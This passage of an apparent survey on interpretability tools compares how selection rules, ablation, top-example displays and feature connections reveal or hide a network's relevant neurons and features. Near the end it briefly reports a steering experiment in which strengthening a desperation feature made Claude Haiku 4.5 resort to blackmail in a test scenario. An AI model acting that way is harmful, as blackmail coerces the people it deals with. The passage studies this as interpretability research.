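Even an accurate graph explains the model's answer to only one prompt, and small changes to the wording can produce a different graph. Franco and colleagues grouped their graphs by shared signals. The graphs for GPT-2 Small formed two clusters based on the order of the names. When the person receiving the object was named second, like Kelly in "Jack and Kelly", an important head relied on signals for the second item in a pair. When that person was named first, the same head used more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the clusters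 depended more on the surface wording.

Ameisen and colleagues had similar trouble with features. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", but no feature was active on all of them. A developer who wants a general explanation therefore has to draw many graphs and decide which features from different graphs belong together.

An alternative is to map the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. But many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues tried multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. This made the connections easier to interpret, but it also gave prominence to some extremely small weights and didn't handle suppression well.

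The researchers had more success when they restricted the map to one task. For two-digit addition, they selected the 2,931 features that were prominent in the research model across 10,000 problems, and most connections then made sense. Addition suits this approach because they could run every possible problem and see when each feature was active, which they can't do for questions in ordinary language.

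## How the selection rule changes what is seen

Two of these tools can show different neurons from the same layer, even with the same data. Suppose a network sorts pictures into fish, birds and trucks, and its last hidden layer has four neurons. This invented table gives each neuron's average activation on each class and the weight that connects it to the "fish" output.

| Neuron | Fish | Bird | Truck | Weight to "fish" |
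|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The display has room for two neurons, and the user wants to know about fish. Three ways of scoring the neurons produce three different displays.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Neurons shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on fish | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 | A and B |
| Average on fish minus the mean of the other classes | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | B and C |
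| Average on fish times the weight | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | D and B |

Sorting by activation, as in ActiVis, puts A first, although A has a weight of zero and adds nothing to the fish score. Subtracting the other classes removes A, but D still doesn't appear because its activation is low, even though it has by far the largest weight and supplies 6 of the 10 points in the average fish score.

Grouping the neurons produces the first display again. If CNNVis split them into two clusters, A would be alone and the other three would be together. B is closest to the centre of the second cluster, so the user would see A and B if each cluster had one representative.

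*iNNspector* (2024), a paper on a debugging tool, reports interviews with three developers who seemed more interested in activations than in weights. The paper doesn't test what they would miss as a result, but in this example a display of activations alone would give them little reason to look at D.

Multiplying by the weight can also mislead, because it uses only the fish score, while the network chooses the class with the highest score. If A had a weight of −1 to "truck", it would lower the truck score by 9 on every picture. Removing A could then make the network label fish as trucks, but the rule would still give A a score of zero. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem in their grammar test by measuring each neuron's effect on the difference in score between the right verb and the wrong one.

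### The seven cases side by side

The last column of this table refers to the four limits on a full display: screen space, attention, computing and storage, and the number of classes. Attribution graphs have two rows, one for transcoder features and one for neurons.

| Case | What it reduces | Rule | What stays on screen | What is lost | Limits it eases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiVis | Layers, instances | User picks a layer; tool averages each subset and sorts neurons by one class | Every neuron in the layer, with a row per subset | Other layers; differences within a subset | Screen space; computing and storage |
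| CNNVis | Layers, neurons, connections | One layer per group; clusters of neurons with similar class averages | A few neurons per cluster; strong connections | Unusual members of a cluster; weak connections | Screen space; attention |
| Activation atlas | Activation vectors | Average of the vectors in each cell of a projected map | One picture per cell | Individual neurons; mixtures within a cell | Screen space; attention; classes |
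| Summit | Neurons, connections | Count of images with a strong activation, then PageRank | One class's graph across nine layers | Neurons that suppress others or respond to few of the class's images | Screen space; attention; classes |
| ConceptViz | Features | Similarity between a typed concept and each description | A ranked list and a map of one layer | Features with poor descriptions | Attention |
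| Attribution graph of features | Active features, connections | Influence on one answer, up to 80% of the total | Dozens or hundreds of features, then groups made by hand | Inactive features; the reasons for attention | Screen space; attention |
| Circuit of neurons | Neurons | Attribution to one answer or task | In the Dallas example, 23 neurons in six groups | Neurons that direct attention or have vague descriptions | Screen space; attention |

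Few of the cases reduce the computation much. Summit, for example, produces small graphs but still has to process every training image first.

Only the last two rules select neurons or features by their effect on the output. The others rely mainly on activations or descriptions, so the neurons they show may not matter to the network. Researchers have tested whether they do by switching neurons off.

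### Selective neurons and ablation

Alice, the fictional ActiVis user, notices a neuron that is highly active for one subset and much less active for the others. Kahng and colleagues write that this suggests the neuron may be useful for prediction.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on three image classifiers. They measured a neuron's selectivity as the difference between its mean activation on the class that activates it most and its mean activation on the other classes, divided by the sum of those two means. In the example above, this gives 0 for A, 5/7 = 0.71 for B, 3/7 = 0.43 for C and 1 for D. D comes first because the division removes differences of scale, so a neuron with means of 2, 0 and 0 scores the same as one with 200, 0 and 0.

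Morcos and colleagues set each neuron's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In later layers, selectivity did not predict damage. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons, or the pictures that activate them most, might be misleading.

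Some earlier work had measured performance over all classes together. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) looked at each class separately, in networks including one that recognises 365 kinds of place. When they removed a neuron that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points, so the overall figure can easily hide it.

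More selective neurons also tended to cause a larger drop in their worst-affected class. Some of that drop could be chance, since the largest of 365 changes will usually look substantial. But chance wouldn't explain why the damaged classes generally matched what the neuron responded to, such as waterfalls and fountains for a waterfall neuron.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested small groups of neurons in another network that classifies the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Guessing would give 50% in the second column below.

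| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training images and measured these accuracies on different images, so the result isn't just due to choosing neurons that happened to matter in the test. The pattern was similar for the other classes. A display of 20 neurons can therefore contain most of what a layer contributes to one class, but they found those 20 by removing neurons one at a time, not by looking at activations.

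Removing neurons one at a time can also underestimate a neuron's importance. Suppose a picture needs a score of 5 to count as a fish, and two neurons each contribute 6. The answer changes only if both are removed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raise this objection to earlier ablation studies. They instead add a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity, then measure the resulting network's accuracy.

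Researchers cut average selectivity in a CIFAR-10 network by a factor of 2.5, without losing accuracy, by penalizing selectivity during training. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. On another dataset, lower selectivity improved accuracy by more than two points, whereas higher selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. Networks don't need highly selective neurons. A tool that displayed only selective neurons would show almost nothing for one of these retrained networks, even though the network works as well as the original.

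Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that whether an ordinary network uses its selective neurons depends on the layer. They removed more and more neurons from ResNet-50, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Removing random neurons did more damage in the early and middle layers, while removing selective ones did more in the last layers. The selective neurons in the early layers seem to be left over from the first few passes through the training data, when they mattered more.

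This differs from what Morcos and colleagues found in later layers, possibly because they measured the effect of removing single neurons, which redundancy can hide. Selectivity is a reasonable score for studying one class in the last layers, as many ActiVis users do, but a poor one for studying an early layer or deciding which neurons the whole network needs.

### When the top examples suggest a false meaning

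A tool also has to show what a neuron responds to, and many, including CNNVis, Summit and ConceptViz, do this using the inputs that activate it most.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest a clear meaning that disappears with another dataset. For neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

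The researchers collected the top ten sentences for several neurons in each of four datasets. They did the same for random directions, which are mixtures of all 768 neurons with random weights. Two people then looked for a pattern in each set of ten without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
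|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Top examples for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 |

A pattern in a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron stands for a concept, because random mixtures of neurons produce patterns just as often. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so they lie close together. The few sentences farthest in any given direction are often neighbours, which tend to share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences from Quora and from Wikipedia have different topics.

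The test used the values BERT outputs for a marker at the start of each sentence, not the activations inside a feed-forward block. Feed-forward neurons might do better, as they did in Arora and colleagues' circuits. But an SAE feature's top examples can also be misleading, so the problem isn't limited to BERT.

One precaution is to draw the examples from varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that predict a particular next word and argues that the illusion may not affect them, partly because each neuron's top examples come from at least two collections of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations are all in one kind of text.

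A combined list can also hide the problem. If a neuron's top ten activations are between 9 and 10 on Quora and between 6 and 7 on Wikipedia, the combined top ten will all be from Quora. Such gaps are common. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' data, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two datasets. A tool would show more if it listed the top examples for each dataset separately, with their activations.

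### Features that look alike but act differently

Researchers have more recently studied which features change a model's output when strengthened or weakened. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compare what activates a feature with what it makes the model write. They list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most directly promotes. Their input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model continues "In my experience," and measure how much this raises the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list.

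Features in the Gemma 2 models rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Early-layer features mostly had high input scores, while late-layer features mostly had high output scores. One early feature responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A late feature had an input score of zero, yet amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

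Removing features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of intended words in the steered text, while removing the same number of random features made no significant difference. The paper describes the gain as a factor of two to three. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the gain over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run is smaller. The best filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in the other.

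The output score suits features that promote words directly. A feature in a middle layer may instead act through later features, and middle layers had low scores of both kinds. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) look at those later features in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results that Anthropic published in May.

In one experiment, a model was asked for the colour of grass. Two of its active transcoder features responded to green things, promoted words for green and had similar top examples. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

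To see why only one of the two features had an effect, Goel and colleagues listed the later features that each connects to most strongly, weighting each connection by how the features at its two ends are active together. The feature with an effect led to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". The other led to features for the codes that web pages use for colours, which suggested that it would matter when the model gives such a code. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature did change the answer, to the code for blue.

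They also tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score is 0 if the right feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, so random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
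|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.355 would mean that the right feature ranked about 2.4 on average, compared with 2.8 for top examples alone and 3 for guessing. The improvement is modest and was measured on only ten groups. The researchers also chose features that looked alike, so top examples are probably more useful in ordinary cases than this test suggests.

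Connections between features can add information that a description lacks. For example, ConceptViz could list connected later features next to each search result. Goel and colleagues compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that, when strengthened, made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario.

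A tool can also apply two rules in turn. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first keeps the 300 features whose activation frequency rises most from neutral prompts to task prompts. It then discards any that barely change the probabilities of the next token. This avoids testing thousands of features, but the first rule must not keep too few. In the four-neuron example, keeping only the top two neurons by difference would remove D before the second rule was applied, while keeping the top three would retain it.

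### Checks a tool can offer

A tool can help users judge a selection by showing how much it leaves out. This table lists that amount for each of the three displays in the four-neuron example. It also gives the fish score, originally 10, after setting only the shown neurons to zero and after setting only the hidden neurons to zero.

| Neurons shown | Share of activation on fish | Share of fish score | Score without shown neurons | Score without hidden neurons |
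|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 68% | 30% | 7 | 3 |
| B and C | 50% | 40% | 6 | 4 |
| D and B | 36% | 90% | 1 | 9 |

A and B have the largest share of the activation but the smallest share of the score. Two neurons chosen at random would supply 50% of the score on average, so this display explains the output less well than a random one would. A tool that printed only the share of activation would make the display of A and B look like the best of the three.

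The share of a network that a tool shows depends on what the tool counts. In each layer, Summit keeps neurons that together hold up to 7.5% of the total PageRank score, so the neurons left out of the graph hold more than 92%. Users would probably want to know this figure, although it doesn't mean that the graph misses 92% of what matters.

Showing a random sample of the hidden neurons would let users compare them with the selected ones. If 5% of the hidden neurons were relevant to the user's question, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them 64% of the time. A sample of that size would usually miss a rare neuron like D. A tool could also show top examples for a random direction, to remind users how easily a pattern can appear.

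Switching to a second rule can also reveal neurons that the first one missed. In the example, changing from ranking by activation to ranking by activation times weight replaces A with D. A neuron that appears under both rules, as B does, is less likely to have been selected only because of how one score works.

The most direct check is to remove the shown neurons and the hidden ones in separate runs, as in the last two columns. The hidden set in a real layer is usually far larger, so the tool should also remove random sets of the same size as the shown one. For a display about one class, the tool should measure accuracy on that class. Accuracy over all classes would make the 20 ski-resort neurons look useless, because it fell to 2.1% when only those neurons were kept.

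The result also depends on what replaces the activation. If A had a weight of 1 to "fish", setting A to zero would lower the fish score by 9. Fixing A at its average would change nothing, because A outputs 9 for every class. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their averages harmed performance more than setting them to zero, so a tool needs to display which method it used.

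None of the papers on the seven cases describes a display that includes a random sample of hidden neurons. The papers vary more on the other three checks.

| Case | Share left out | Second rule | Ablation of shown against hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiVis | No neurons removed from a chosen layer | Sorting by another class | No |
| CNNVis | No | Three measures of importance, which change the size of the pictures | No |
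| Activation atlas | No | Filters by rank or magnitude | No, but patches test some icons |
| Summit | Implied by the 7.5% cut-off | Slider based on activation counts | No |
| ConceptViz | No | Features active on the same tokens | No, but users can steer single features |
| Attribution graph of features | Yes, as a completeness score | In the paper's tests | In part, through tests of selected features |
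| Circuit of neurons | Measured by ablation | In the paper's tests | Yes, for the grammar task |

Choosing neurons by their contribution to the final result would be a useful second rule. CNNVis includes this measure, but Liu and colleagues don't use it to choose which neurons represent a cluster, so a neuron that contributes a lot can still be left out of the display.

Some of the missing checks would be easy to add. Kahng and colleagues write that ActiVis could display gradients instead of activations, which would show how strongly the output responds to each neuron. Hohman and colleagues suggest that Summit could replace activation counts with relevance scores, which estimate each neuron's contribution to the output. Ablating the shown neurons and then the hidden ones, to compare the effects, takes only two extra runs over the test data, plus a few for random sets. Ranking neurons by ablation,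 as Bau and colleagues did, takes a separate run for each of the 512 neurons in the layer.
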